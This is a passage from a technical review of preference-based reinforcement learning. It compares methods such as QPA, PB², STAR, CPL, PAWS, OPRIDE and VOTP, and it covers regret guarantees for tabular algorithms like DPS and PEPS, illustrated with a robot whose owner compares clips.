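| Four-legged walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid standing | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
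| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Robot arm opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

Each figure averages five runs that often varied widely. For four-legged walking, QPA's standard deviation was about 300, larger than its lead over PEBBLE. QPA's scores also reflect the combined effect of its three changes. In a separate test on three tasks, PEBBLE improved considerably when the only change was to choose recent clips, which is better evidence for the explanation.

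Hu and colleagues then drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole buffer, in case older clips would lead the agent to better regions, but performance fell. They think old experience contains good behaviour only by chance, so most of these questions are wasted.

### When all the clips look alike

The error bound for QPA covers how accurately an agent evaluates its current behaviour, not whether much better behaviour exists. Suppose the robot has settled on starting every crossing with a gentle move, but its owner has c at 0.5 and would like "fast, fast" best. The owner sees "gentle, gentle, fast" next to four gentle moves and truthfully prefers the first. None of the owner's answers involve a fast move from square 0, so if the reward model scores the moves on each square separately, its score for that move remains a guess. If the guess is too low, the robot doesn't try the move, and the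 owner never gets the chance to prefer it. Settling on mediocre behaviour in this way is called premature convergence.

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, address the problem by training a small population of agents that have to behave differently from one another. They use three agents with one shared reward model. One agent, the anchor, simply maximises the learned reward. The other two are explorers, and each explorer i maximises

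r̂(s, a) + λ log q(i | s).

The discriminator q is a network that estimates which agent visited a given state. If all three agents visit a state equally often, q is one third and its logarithm is −1.1. If only agent i goes there, q is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0. The extra term therefore penalises an explorer for going where the others go. The weight λ is 0.25 for walking and running tasks and 0.5 for navigation.

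An explorer rewarded only for being different could end up doing something pointless, such as lying in a corner. The extra term therefore applies only while the explorer's return under the learned reward is at least 90% of the anchor's. After each round of answers, the explorers restart from copies of the anchor's networks, and the term is off for about 5,000 steps while all three agents adjust to the refitted reward. The questions then compare recent clips from across the population.

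Driss and colleagues show this working as intended in a maze. After four answers, the reward models in both PB² and QPA favoured the upper left, a dead end. QPA's agent was still there after 20 answers. In PB², one of the three agents found the better route by the twelfth answer, and comparisons between its clips and the other agents' corrected the shared reward model. By the sixteenth answer, all three were heading the right way. This is one illustrative case, and the averages over five runs are less clear-cut.

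| Task | Answers | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | Population with reward ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open area | 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 | −321 |
| Open area | 6 | −141 | −285 | −156 | −168 |
| Open area | 8 | −179 | −235 | −196 | −214 |
| Open area | 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 | −116 |
| Maze | 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 | 30 |
| Maze | 12 | 85 | 64 | 81 | 73 |
| Maze | 16 | 132 | 116 | 91 | 118 |
| Maze | 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 | 107 |

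Higher scores are better, so the best scores in the open area are those closest to zero. PB² leads in six of the eight rows, but it comes last in the maze with 8 answers and behind QPA in the open area with 10. Driss's group say the 90% rule guarantees performance at least as good as a single agent's. That can hold only when performance is measured by the learned reward, which is still badly wrong after a handful of answers.

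On walking and running tasks, PB² and QPA did about equally well with an error-free teacher. Another simulated teacher answered at random whenever two clips had returns within 10% of each other, since people also struggle to tell similar clips apart. With this teacher, PB² reached a return of about 750 on two-legged walking, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. Clips from three different agents are less likely to be near-ties, so fewer of the answers are random. No people took part in the experiments, so whether they would find the clips easier to judge is untested.

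This is compatible with Hu's finding that a wider range of clips does harm, because the two methods widen the range in different ways. The whole replay buffer is full of behaviour that the agent has already abandoned, whereas PB² takes its clips from current policies that the reward model rates nearly as highly as the best one. PB² also worked best with only three or four agents. A fifth added variety but brought no further benefit, possibly because it spread the ten questions per round too thinly.

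The last column of the table reports a test of whether an ensemble of reward models could supply the variety by itself. Driss and colleagues kept the population but replaced the explorers' extra term with a separate reward model for each agent. Each reward model is a different guess about what the teacher wants, so in principle the agents should behave differently. But the reward models turned out very similar, so the agents' paths largely overlapped. On the walking and running tasks, this version performed much like QPA, which has a single reward model. The researchers conclude that ordinary ensembles represent uncertainty about the reward poorly, which may also help explain why choosing questions by disagreement so often fails to help. Their navigation scores support this conclusion less well, because the ensemble version did clearly better than QPA on average in the open area with four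 or six answers, though the runs varied a lot.

### Overfitting to a few answers

Even when the questions are well chosen, the reward model has very little training data. A neural network with many thousands of adjustable weights can fit 100 answers perfectly and still score new behaviour badly. *STAR*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, traces part of this overfitting to the loss function. The teacher usually sees each pair only once. If the teacher prefers the first clip, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling however large the difference in estimated returns, G₁ − G₂, becomes, so training pushes the network towards extreme confidence in every answer.

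STAR replaces the labels 1 and 0 with 1 − η and η, for some small number η. The loss for a pair is then lowest when the difference in returns is

G₁ − G₂ = log((1 − η) / η).

The ideal difference is 2.2 when η is 0.1 and 4.6 when η is 0.01. Exceeding the ideal difference now raises the loss. Christiano and colleagues had already assumed that 10% of answers are random, to allow for human error. Their adjustment limits how strongly one surprising answer can affect the model, but there is still no finite difference that minimises the loss when the teacher gives only one answer to a pair.

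The second part of STAR is meant to reduce the critic's overestimates. The policy favours actions with high estimated values, and some of those estimates are high only by mistake. Because the critic's target includes its own estimate for the next state, the mistake spreads to earlier states. STAR trains an additional, more conservative critic that uses only actions in the replay buffer, and it penalises the policy for straying far from the actions this critic favours. On the cheetah running task, STAR's critic overestimated the true value by 7%, compared with 32% for SURF, which adds the reward model's own confident predictions as extra labels, and 25% for MRN, which adjusts the reward model according to how well the critic performs.

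Bai and colleagues compared the methods on six simulated tasks with an error-free teacher. STAR averaged 94% of the score that soft actor-critic reached with the true reward, compared with 70% for MRN, 53% for PEBBLE and 43% for SURF. On a task where a robot arm opens a window, STAR's success rate fell from 65% to 50% without the softened labels, 41% without the cautious critic and 10% without either. The best η was larger on tasks with fewer answers from the teacher, as one would expect if the softened labels counter overfitting.

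The main comparison leaves out QPA, so it doesn't show whether STAR or QPA makes better use of answers. Both papers report scores for cheetah running with 100 answers, 714 for STAR and 653 for QPA, but they used different learning algorithms and training setups. STAR and PEBBLE each trained a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 human answers, compared with 900 in 2017. The evidence consists of videos, and nobody scored the backflips on a common scale, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

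## How can a policy be learned from comparisons already collected?

Testing an unfinished policy on a road or in a hospital could injure someone, but such places may already hold large records of past behaviour. Offline preference-based reinforcement learning uses these records without trying anything new in the environment. The learner receives a fixed dataset of states, actions and next states without rewards, and a much smaller set of clip pairs that a teacher has compared. The dataset doesn't have to come from a single expert, as *Beyond Reward* (2023) points out, so imitating it may produce mediocre behaviour.

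The main danger, which *RENEW* (2026) describes, is that the new policy may choose actions that the store barely covers. The learner cannot collect more data to correct its mistakes, so they compound. When a practising robot rushes because of a wrong score, its owner's next answers can correct the score, but an offline learner gets no further answers. Guarantees for offline methods therefore depend on coverage, which is how well the store includes the behaviour of a good policy.

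### The two-stage method

The standard approach first fits a reward model to the compared pairs, using the same cross-entropy loss as before. The reward model then scores every move in the store, and an offline reinforcement learning algorithm learns a policy from the scored moves. Most researchers use implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates action values only from actions in the store and then imitates the more valuable ones. IQL combined with an ordinary reward model is called P-IQL. With this approach, a few comparisons can make the whole store useful, including clips nobody has judged.

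Training a policy to maximize a reward model's scores also favors routes that the model scores too highly. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a small example. The best stored route goes through state 3. An offline algorithm can join parts of two stored routes into a new one through state 4. The last step of the new route is worth 2, but the reward model gives it 3, so the new route looks best and the algorithm chooses it.

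A poor reward model can be worse than none. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a simulated robot arm that pushes an object. IQL scored 58 when every stored move had a reward of zero, but only 11 with rewards that an earlier method, OPRL, had learned from ten comparisons. Offline algorithms can do well without a useful reward because they tend to stay close to stored behaviour. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) considers many offline benchmarks unsuitable for this reason.

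### Learning the policy directly

A direct method does without a reward model and adjusts the policy until it agrees with the comparisons. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) dropped the separate reward model, and *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL; Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) then removed reinforcement learning as well. CPL is based on the regret model, in which people tend to prefer the clip whose actions have the higher total advantage.

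CPL also assumes that the agent earns a bonus for varying its actions, with a weight α. Under this assumption, a known result links the best policy π* to the advantage A*:

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s).

The advantage here includes the bonus, so even the best action usually has a value below zero. CPL can therefore replace the unknown advantage with the log-probability that the policy gives to each action. The score of a clip becomes

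S(σ) = α Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

and the loss for a preferred clip σ⁺ and a rejected clip σ⁻ is

loss = −log [exp(S(σ⁺)) / (exp(S(σ⁺)) + exp(S(σ⁻)))].

Suppose the owner prefers "fast, fast" to "gentle, gentle", and α and γ are both 1. For each clip, exp(S) is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to its moves. If the robot chooses every move with probability 0.5, both products are 0.25, so the predicted probability of the owner's answer is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Training might raise the probability of a fast move to 0.8 on squares 0 and 2. The products become 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the fast clip and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for the gentle one, so the predicted probability rises to 0.86 and the loss falls to 0.15. The same training has made the robot more likely to move fast, so no separate policy needs to be trained.

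The probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, so this design removes the free constant that can make a robot with a reward model delay finishing its task. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy if it has unlimited comparisons and people judge them by regret.

With limited data, many policies can have the same loss. Suppose the robot could also reverse, but never does so in the store. A policy could halve the probabilities of gentle and fast moves everywhere and give the remaining probability to reversing. Both products would shrink to a quarter, so the loss would stay the same. CPL therefore multiplies the rejected clip's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. Lowering both scores by the same amount now raises the loss, which discourages actions outside the store. *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset* (Qiu, Cui and colleagues,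 2026) instead generates artificial behaviour outside the store and trains the policy to favour successful demonstrations over both this behaviour and stored failures.

Hejna's group tested CPL on six tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. The stored behavior came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and a simulated teacher compared it by regret, as CPL assumes. With 10,000 comparisons, CPL beat P-IQL on five of the six tasks when the agent observed the state directly. When the agent saw only camera images, the two methods did about equally well on most tasks, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and used less than a quarter as many weights.

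The researchers also used human answers that Kim and colleagues had collected for simulated walking and hopping. Because they had so few answers, they trained a model to predict which of two whole clips the person would prefer, then used its predictions to label many more pairs for CPL. In the table, 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert.

| Robot and store | Human answers | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
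|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged, with expert data | 100 | 89 | 87 | 109 |
| One-legged, without expert data | 500 | 60 | 79 | 72 |
| Two-legged, with expert data | 100 | 100 | 110 | 109 |
| Two-legged, without expert data | 500 | 72 | 77 | 48 |

CPL did well when the stored data included expert behaviour but had mixed results otherwise. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the preference labels behind its worst result didn't follow regret, because the one person who gave them used rules planned in advance.

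### Updating the policy on whole clips

Reward models and advantage functions are learned from whole clips, but most algorithms then use them to evaluate single moves. This leads to the credit assignment problem. If a two-move clip has a total advantage of −1, the total doesn't determine how much each move contributed, so the algorithm may discourage the wrong move.

In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch a distribution shift, because the advantage function is trained on whole clips but has to evaluate single moves when the policy learns. It is not a preference shift, since the teacher wants the same thing throughout.

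PAWS uses whole clips for both steps. It first fits an advantage function to the comparisons, with the logistic model applied to each clip's total advantage A(σ). It then gives the clip a weight of

w(σ) = exp(A(σ) / T),

where T is a positive number that controls how strongly PAWS favours the better clips. Finally, the policy imitates the stored moves by maximising

Σ w(σ) Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where the outer sum runs over clips and the inner sum over the moves in each clip. With T at 1, a clip with a total advantage of 0 has a weight of 1, and a clip with a total of −1 has a weight of 0.37. Both moves in the worse clip get this weight, so it doesn't matter how the advantage function divides the blame between them.

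The policy imitates good and bad clips almost equally if T is too large, and learns from only a few clips if T is too small. PAWS therefore chooses T to reach a target effective number of clips, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each clip's weight. Four clips with equal weights count as four, but they count as about one if a single clip has nearly all the weight. For the robot-arm tasks, Taranovic's group set the target to 10% of the available clips.

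They compared the methods on ten Meta-World tasks with a simulated teacher. The table gives average success rates, using the transformer version of PAWS.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 46% | 57% |
| CPL | 43% | 68% |
| P-IQL | 49% | 71% |
| Preference Transformer | 50% | 74% |
| PAWS | 52% | 78% |

PAWS's lead over Preference Transformer is negligible with 50 comparisons and clearer with 500. Better evidence for the design is that, with 500 comparisons, the success rate fell from 78% to 63% when the policy learned from single-move advantages instead. It fell to 64% when the researchers kept the same advantage function, trained on 64-step clips, but cut the clips into 8-step pieces for the policy update. Ten people also gave 50 answers each on two tasks. PAWS opened a door in 82% of attempts, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer, and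 pressed a button in 57%, compared with 55%.

The stored data suited PAWS. They came from four policies ranging from poor to good, so all the moves in a clip tended to be of similar quality. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that weighting single moves would probably work better if clips mixed good and bad moves. The success rates for both PAWS and CPL are also optimistic because they come from the best stretch of training, and someone without the true reward would not know when to stop.

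### Learning what can happen before what is wanted

Stored data show where actions lead, even without rewards. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) present FB-PbRL, which learns this before using any comparisons by estimating the successor measure. This is the expected number of future visits to each state and action under a given policy, with later visits discounted.

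Without discounting, the crossing "gentle, gentle, fast" contains two gentle moves and one fast move. Multiplying each count by its reward and adding the results gives a return of −3.5 if c is 0.5 and −5 if c is 2. The counts don't depend on c, so the learner can estimate them before finding out what the owner wants.

A robot with many possible states cannot keep a separate count for each one. FB-PbRL instead trains two networks, F and B, whose outputs are lists of numbers. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, written F · B, gives an approximate successor measure. A third list, z, represents the task and has a few hundred entries at most. During pre-training on the store, a policy learns to act well for many different values of z. The estimated value of an action is

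Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z.

Finding out what the teacher wants now means finding the right z. FB-PbRL averages B over each clip to obtain b(σ), and chooses z to minimise

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(z · b(σ⁻) − z · b(σ⁺)))].

The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with z · B as the reward, so this does fit a simple reward model, although Yang, Hsu and colleagues say it avoids learning one. It fits only a few hundred numbers instead of a large network, and the loss has no false minima where the search could get stuck. This holds as long as F and B stay fixed. The full method then fine-tunes them together with z, because features learned without a task may not suit the task the teacher has in mind.

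The researchers tested the method on 16 simulated tasks with 2,000 comparisons each. The stored behaviour came from agents that had explored without a task, so little of it was good. The table compares average returns with those of OPRL, the best earlier method in three of the four groups.

| Group of four tasks | OPRL | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 276 | 622 |
| Two-legged robot | 254 | 763 |
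| Four-legged robot | 631 | 847 |
| Point moving to a corner | 338 | 571 |

On the four-legged tasks, cutting the number of comparisons to 200 reduced performance by only about 10%. Fine-tuning with an ordinary reward model instead of the loss above lowered the average return from 847 to 714, so pre-training alone doesn't explain the result. But pre-training cannot teach behaviour that is missing from the stored data. That data contained few visits to the bottom-right corner, and FB-PbRL scored just 6 on the bottom-right task.

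With human answers, the gains were less consistent. FB-PbRL pressed a button in 71% of attempts, compared with 70% for LiRE, which builds ranked lists from the answers. In a task where a robot hand manipulates a pen, FB-PbRL scored 89 and DPPO, a direct method, scored 75 with one dataset, but with another FB-PbRL scored 70 and DPPO 76. Yang and Hsu's group think the second dataset was too small for good pre-training.

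### Choosing ten questions from the store

If the teacher is still available, the learner can choose which stored clips to ask about. OPRL, introduced in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), can choose pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees. Yang, Hu and colleagues object that this wastes questions on details of the reward that have no bearing on the best policy. Their method, OPRIDE, trains a value function for each reward model and looks for disagreement about values instead. If V₁ and V₂ are two of these functions, it chooses the trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that maximise

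|(V₁(τ₁) − V₂(τ₁)) − (V₁(τ₂) − V₂(τ₂))|.

Suppose V₁ gives two trajectories values of 10 and 4, while V₂ gives them 16 and 10. Although the values differ, both functions rate the first trajectory higher by 6. The formula gives 0, so OPRIDE would not query the teacher about this pair. If V₂ gives them 5 and 9 instead, the two functions rank the trajectories differently. The formula gives 10, and the teacher's answer would help to show which function is wrong.

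OPRIDE also guards against overestimated rewards. It lowers the discount factor γ where the ensemble's action values differ most, so that uncertain future rewards count for less.

With ten questions per task, OPRIDE scored an average of 65 on ten Meta-World tasks, compared with 57 for IDRL, which also chooses informative questions, and 30 for OPRL. On six tasks in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze, OPRIDE's lead over IDRL was smaller, at 57 to 53. The choice of questions mattered most on some of the harder arm tasks. When the arm had to sweep an object, OPRIDE scored 79 with its own questions, 29 with random ones and 18 with questions chosen by reward disagreement. The benefit was less obvious on the pushing task, where OPRIDE scored 59 and IQL scored 58 with zero rewards.

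### Spreading a few answers across the store

In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a few answered comparisons to label thousands of other pairs of clips. Their method, VOTP, uses a neural network trained on videos of everyday human activities to turn each clip into a list of numbers. Similar lists indicate similar behaviour.

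VOTP then matches labelled clips with unlabelled ones by optimal transport. Each clip has a fixed weight to divide among its matches, and the algorithm divides the weights so that matched clips are as similar as possible overall. Suppose the teacher prefers clip A to clip B, and the learner has to label clips X and Y.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The evidence that X is better than Y is the strength of the match A–X and B–Y minus the strength of the reverse match, here 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. VOTP adds up this evidence over all the teacher's answers, keeps only the labels with strong evidence, and then trains a reward model and a policy by the two-stage method.

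The table shows results with ten labelled pairs per task. A simulated teacher gave the answers for all but one of the tasks.

| Method | Walking and hopping (score) | Robot arm (success rate) |
|---|---|---|
| CPL | 27 | 42% |
| P-IQL | 65 | 31% |
| LiRE | 83 | 64% |
| VOTP | 93 | 68% |
| IQL with the true reward | 94 | 71% |

VOTP did nearly as well as training on the true reward, though its lead over LiRE on the robot-arm tasks was small. Luu and colleagues also conclude that methods with an explicit reward model work better when there are few answers. The scores for walking and hopping support this, but on the robot-arm tasks CPL did better than P-IQL.

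The researchers also tried VOTP on a real robot arm, with 50 demonstrations per task, half of them successful. A person compared five pairs of clips for lifting a banana and ten pairs for opening a drawer. VOTP succeeded in eight of ten attempts with the banana and seven of ten with the drawer, while P-IQL succeeded in five of ten with each. In one failed attempt to lift the banana, P-IQL's reward model gave high scores to the failed part, but VOTP's did not. Ten attempts per task are too few to measure the difference precisely.

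VOTP depends on the video network detecting what the teacher cares about. Luu and colleagues warn that biases in the network may carry over to the reward model and the policy. Some preferences may also depend on things that video doesn't show. If an owner objects to motor noise, a quiet clip and a noisy one can look the same, so VOTP would have no basis for labelling them differently.

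## What can be guaranteed when states and actions can be listed?

Experiments show how a method performed on particular tasks, but they don't establish how many comparisons would be enough on a new one. Proofs about this exist mainly for the tabular setting, where there are few enough states and actions to list. The learner can keep a separate record for every action in every state, so the proofs don't have to account for how well a neural network generalises. The goal is usually an ε-optimal policy, whose expected return is within ε of the best possible. Step complexity is the number of steps in the environment that suffice to find such a policy, and comparison complexity is the number of answers from the teacher that suffice.

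### The better policy can lose most comparisons

A learner that compares policies by which wins more often can choose the one with the lower expected return when outcomes depend on chance. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, describe one policy that earns a return of 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and another that always earns 0.01. The first policy's expected return is 0.1, ten times that of the second, but a teacher who always picks the higher return prefers it in only 10% of comparisons.

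Policies can even beat one another in a circle. In the following example, each policy has three equally likely returns.

| Policy | Possible returns | Expected return | Policy it beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 10 | 5.33 | B, in 5 of 9 pairings |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | C, in 5 of 9 pairings |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | A, in 5 of 9 pairings |

A's return of 10 is higher than all three of B's returns, and its returns of 2 and 4 are each higher than only B's return of 1, so A wins five of the nine comparisons with B. Policy A has the highest expected return of the three policies, but it loses to C.

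The teacher in this example always prefers the higher return, so the cycle comes entirely from chance, although people's own preferences can also form cycles, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out. More answers would not help, because if A's best return were 8.5 instead of 10, its expected return would fall to 4.83, below the other two, and every comparison would still come out the same way. Error-free answers therefore cannot show whether A is the best policy or the worst.

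Xu's group prove that such cycles occur in ordinary decision problems. Their environment offers a single choice between three actions. The first returns 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.01 otherwise, the second always returns 0.02, and the third returns 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The first action wins 20% of comparisons with the second, the second wins 40% with the third, and the third wins 48% with the first. So the first usually loses to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, even though the third has the highest expected return, at 0.30.

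One option is to change the goal. Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues, in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*, describe a racing driver who wants to maximise the chance of beating the other drivers. Expected return would be the wrong measure for this driver. A suitable solution is the von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy. In the table above, it picks A, B or C with equal probability at the start of each episode. It ties with all three, but its expected return is 5.11, lower than A's.

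Gilbert and colleagues prove that their learning algorithm eventually converges to such a mixture when preferences concern only the state in which an episode ends, but they don't prove how many comparisons it needs. Xu and colleagues don't pursue this solution because finding it usually involves handling exponentially many policies. With 20 states and two actions, there are about a million policies that always take the same action in the same state. According to *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), the von Neumann winner is the same as the ordinary best policy if preferences follow a reward and the outcome of every action is certain.

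### An assumption that rules out the cycles

Xu's group keep expected return as the goal and make an assumption about the teacher instead. Let V₁(s) and V₂(s) be the expected returns of two policies from state s. Whenever V₁(s) is higher, they assume that

P(policy 1 beats policy 2 from s) ≥ 1/2 + C₀ (V₁(s) − V₂(s)).

The probability refers to comparing one random trajectory from each policy, and C₀ is a positive constant, the same for all policies and states. If C₀ is 0.5, a policy worth 0.1 more than another must win at least 55% of the time. The policy with the highest expected return therefore beats every other policy more than half the time, which makes it a Condorcet winner.

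Xu and colleagues prove that the assumption holds in two cases. In one, the teacher's probability of preferring a trajectory rises linearly with the difference in returns. For example, if returns lie between 0 and 1, the probability could be one half plus half the difference. In the example with the rare return of 1, this teacher prefers 1 to 0.01 with a probability of 99.5%, and 0 to 0.01 with a probability of 49.5%. The better policy then wins 54.5% of comparisons, up from 10% with a teacher who makes no errors, because this teacher errs often when returns are close but rarely when they are far apart.

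In the other case, the environment is deterministic, meaning each action in a given state always has the same outcome, and the teacher picks the trajectory with the higher return with some fixed probability above one half. Each policy then produces only one trajectory from a given state, so the return of that trajectory equals the policy's value there. The robot's room is deterministic as long as the floor isn't slippery.

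The Bradley-Terry model satisfies the assumption if it describes comparisons between the policies' expected returns. Most reward learning applies the model to single trajectories, where the assumption can fail. For example, a policy that earns 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise has twice the expected return of a policy that always earns 1, but the logistic formula gives it only a 42% chance of being preferred. If all returns are a tenth as large, that chance rises to 52%. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small differences and flattens for large ones, so the assumption is safest when the teacher's answers are noisy compared with the spread of returns.

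### Dueling Posterior Sampling

In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) gave what was, to their knowledge, the first guarantee for learning from trajectory comparisons. Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS) maintains two probability distributions, one over how the environment responds to actions and one over the reward for each action in each state. Each round has four steps.

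1. The agent draws a complete guess about the environment and the rewards from these distributions, and computes the best policy for that guess.
2. It does the same with a second, independent draw.
3. It follows each policy for one episode, and the teacher compares the two trajectories.
4. It updates both distributions.

At first the distributions are wide, so the two guesses differ a lot and the agent tries many things. As evidence accumulates, the guesses converge and both policies approach the best one. The random draws also keep the agent from settling on a policy too early. If the robot has never moved fast from square 0, the reward for that move stays uncertain, and eventually a draw will be high enough that the robot tries it.

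To assign credit, DPS counts how often each action occurs in each state and uses linear regression to fit a reward for each pair of state and action. Its proof uses the straight-line model of the teacher. Only the difference between the two sets of counts affects the teacher's answer. The crossings "fast, fast" and "gentle, gentle, fast" both include a fast move from square 2, so comparing them gives no information about that move. If the move is bad, the robot still loses return on it in both crossings. Novoseller and colleagues found that standard proofs for numerical rewards did not carry over, because they assume that the agent learns about every move on which it loses return.

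Their own proof relates the return lost in each round to the information gained. With A actions, S states and h steps per episode, there are at most A^(Sh) deterministic policies if the choice can also depend on the step. For two actions, 20 states and five steps, that is 2¹⁰⁰, so 100 bits of information are enough to single out the best policy. Novoseller's group divide the squared expected loss in a round by the information that the answer gives about the best policy. If this ratio stays below some limit, the agent can lose a lot only in rounds that teach it a lot, and there is only so much to learn. They show that the ratio eventually falls to SA/2 or less. This leads to an expected regret, the total return lost during learning, that grows like

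S √(2AT log A),

where T is the number of steps. A hundred times as many steps increase the regret only tenfold, so the average loss per step falls to a tenth.

The guarantee is only asymptotic, so it describes how fast regret grows after enough learning, not the regret after any particular number of steps. The limit on the ratio requires the estimate of the environment to have converged. Novoseller and colleagues argue that this matters little, since the agent observes directly where its actions lead but has to infer rewards from comparisons. But the proof also relies on the sampled policies converging to the best one, so the full bound would not necessarily hold from the start even if the environment were known in advance. Xu and colleagues object that the number of steps needed to converge could grow exponentially with the length of an episode. They also consider DPS too slow to compute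 for more than a few states.

In simulations, DPS performed better than its guarantee might suggest. Novoseller's group tested it on a six-state task where a small reward is easy to find and a large one is not, on random environments with ten states and five actions, and on a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. They compared it with Every Visit Preference Monte Carlo (EPMC), an earlier method that uses preferences between whole trajectories to estimate which of two actions in a state has the higher value (*EPMC*, 2013). DPS clearly outperformed EPMC in all three environments. It was also competitive with a similar algorithm that received the true rewards.

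However, EPMC explores by taking random actions with a fixed probability and assumes that compared trajectories start in the same state, so it was a weak baseline for an algorithm designed to explore efficiently. The version of DPS that often did best used Gaussian process regression, which is more flexible than linear regression, but this version has no complete regret proof. On the six-state task, most versions did better with moderately noisy answers than with nearly error-free ones. Novoseller and colleagues suggest that nearly error-free answers make it harder for the agent to abandon the small reward.

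### Working backwards with a simulator

Xu and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds after a finite number of comparisons. Their simpler algorithm, Preference-based Policy Search (PPS), requires a simulator that can place the agent in any state. It starts with the last decision of an episode and works backwards, treating each state as a dueling bandit, the one-state version of the problem, in which a learner must find the best of several options by comparing pairs of them. The options here are the actions available in that state, and after taking one, the agent follows the policy PPS has already found for the later steps.

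The robot only moves forward in the room, so PPS can begin at the square nearest the dock. For an owner with c at 0.5, PPS proceeds as follows.

| Square | Options that the owner compares | Returns | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | gentle / fast | −1 / −1.5 | gentle |
| 2 | gentle, gentle / fast | −2 / −1.5 | fast |
| 1 | gentle, fast / fast, gentle | −2.5 / −2.5 | either |
| 0 | gentle, then the best from square 1 / fast, fast | −3.5 / −3 | fast |

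Four comparisons are enough here because the owner makes no mistakes and each move always has the same outcome. The learner finds out which single actions are better in the long run, although the owner only compares complete runs to the dock that start from the same square.

With chance outcomes and an unreliable teacher, PPS has to repeat each comparison many times. Three facts determine how many.

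- The expected loss of the finished policy is the sum of the losses from its decisions at each step. If an episode has H steps, an error of at most ε/H per decision therefore keeps the total below ε.
- A good dueling bandit algorithm needs about A/x² comparisons to find, among A actions, one that loses to no other by a margin of more than x. With x proportional to ε/H, this comes to AH²/ε² per state.
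- There are S states, so the total is about H²SA/ε² comparisons. Each comparison takes up to 2H steps, which gives about H³SA/ε² steps in the simulator.

These expressions omit constants, including C₀, and logarithmic factors. They also assume that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that each state can occur at only one step of an episode.

The second fact also depends on a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose policy 1 beats policy 2 in 60% of comparisons and policy 2 beats policy 3 in 65%. Under this condition, policy 1 must beat policy 3 in at least 65%. Some dueling bandit algorithms also need an upper limit, the stochastic triangle inequality. The margins over 50% here are 10 and 15 points, which add up to 25, so policy 1 can beat policy 3 in at most 75% of comparisons. The review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists dependence on such conditions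 among the main limitations of this approach.

### Getting to every state without a simulator

A real robot cannot jump straight to any state. To practise a decision on square 2, it first has to get there, and on a slippery floor it may sometimes fail. Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS), the main algorithm of Xu and colleagues, solves this with an artificial reward, set without the teacher, of 1 for reaching the target state and 0 for everything else. EULER, an existing algorithm for numerical rewards, uses this reward to learn how to reach the target.

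When the agent reaches the target state, it takes one of the two actions being compared and then follows the policy already found for later steps. The next time it reaches that state, it takes the other action. The teacher compares the two trajectories from the target state onwards, and the dueling bandit algorithm chooses the next pair of actions. When PEPS has finished with one state, it sets up a new artificial reward for reaching another, working from the last step to the first.

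Some states are so hard to reach that practising there would take too many episodes. PEPS can ignore any state that even the policy most likely to reach it visits with probability below ε/(2S), where S is the number of states. Since returns never exceed 1, mistakes in all of these states together lower the expected return by at most ε/2. With 20 states and ε at 0.1, the threshold is one visit in 400 episodes.

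Xu's group analyse two versions of PEPS. The first stops working on a state once its decision there is accurate to about ε/H. It needs no more comparisons than PPS, but it takes extra steps because it has no simulator. The number of extra steps can be very large because this version seeks the same accuracy in every state above the threshold, including those that the agent reaches only once in hundreds of episodes.

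The second version uses the same number of episodes for every state and lets the accuracy vary. A mistake in a rarely visited state does little harm, so the decision there can be less precise. For 20 states, five steps and ε at 0.1, the target accuracy is roughly 0.01 in a state the agent can always reach, and 0.1 in one it reaches once in a hundred episodes. The first version would use 0.02 for both. The second version wastes fewer steps on rare states, but it needs more answers from the teacher about common ones.

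### What the bounds amount to

The table gives the bounds for 20 states, two actions, five steps and ε at 0.1, again without constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Comparisons | Steps |
|---|---|---|
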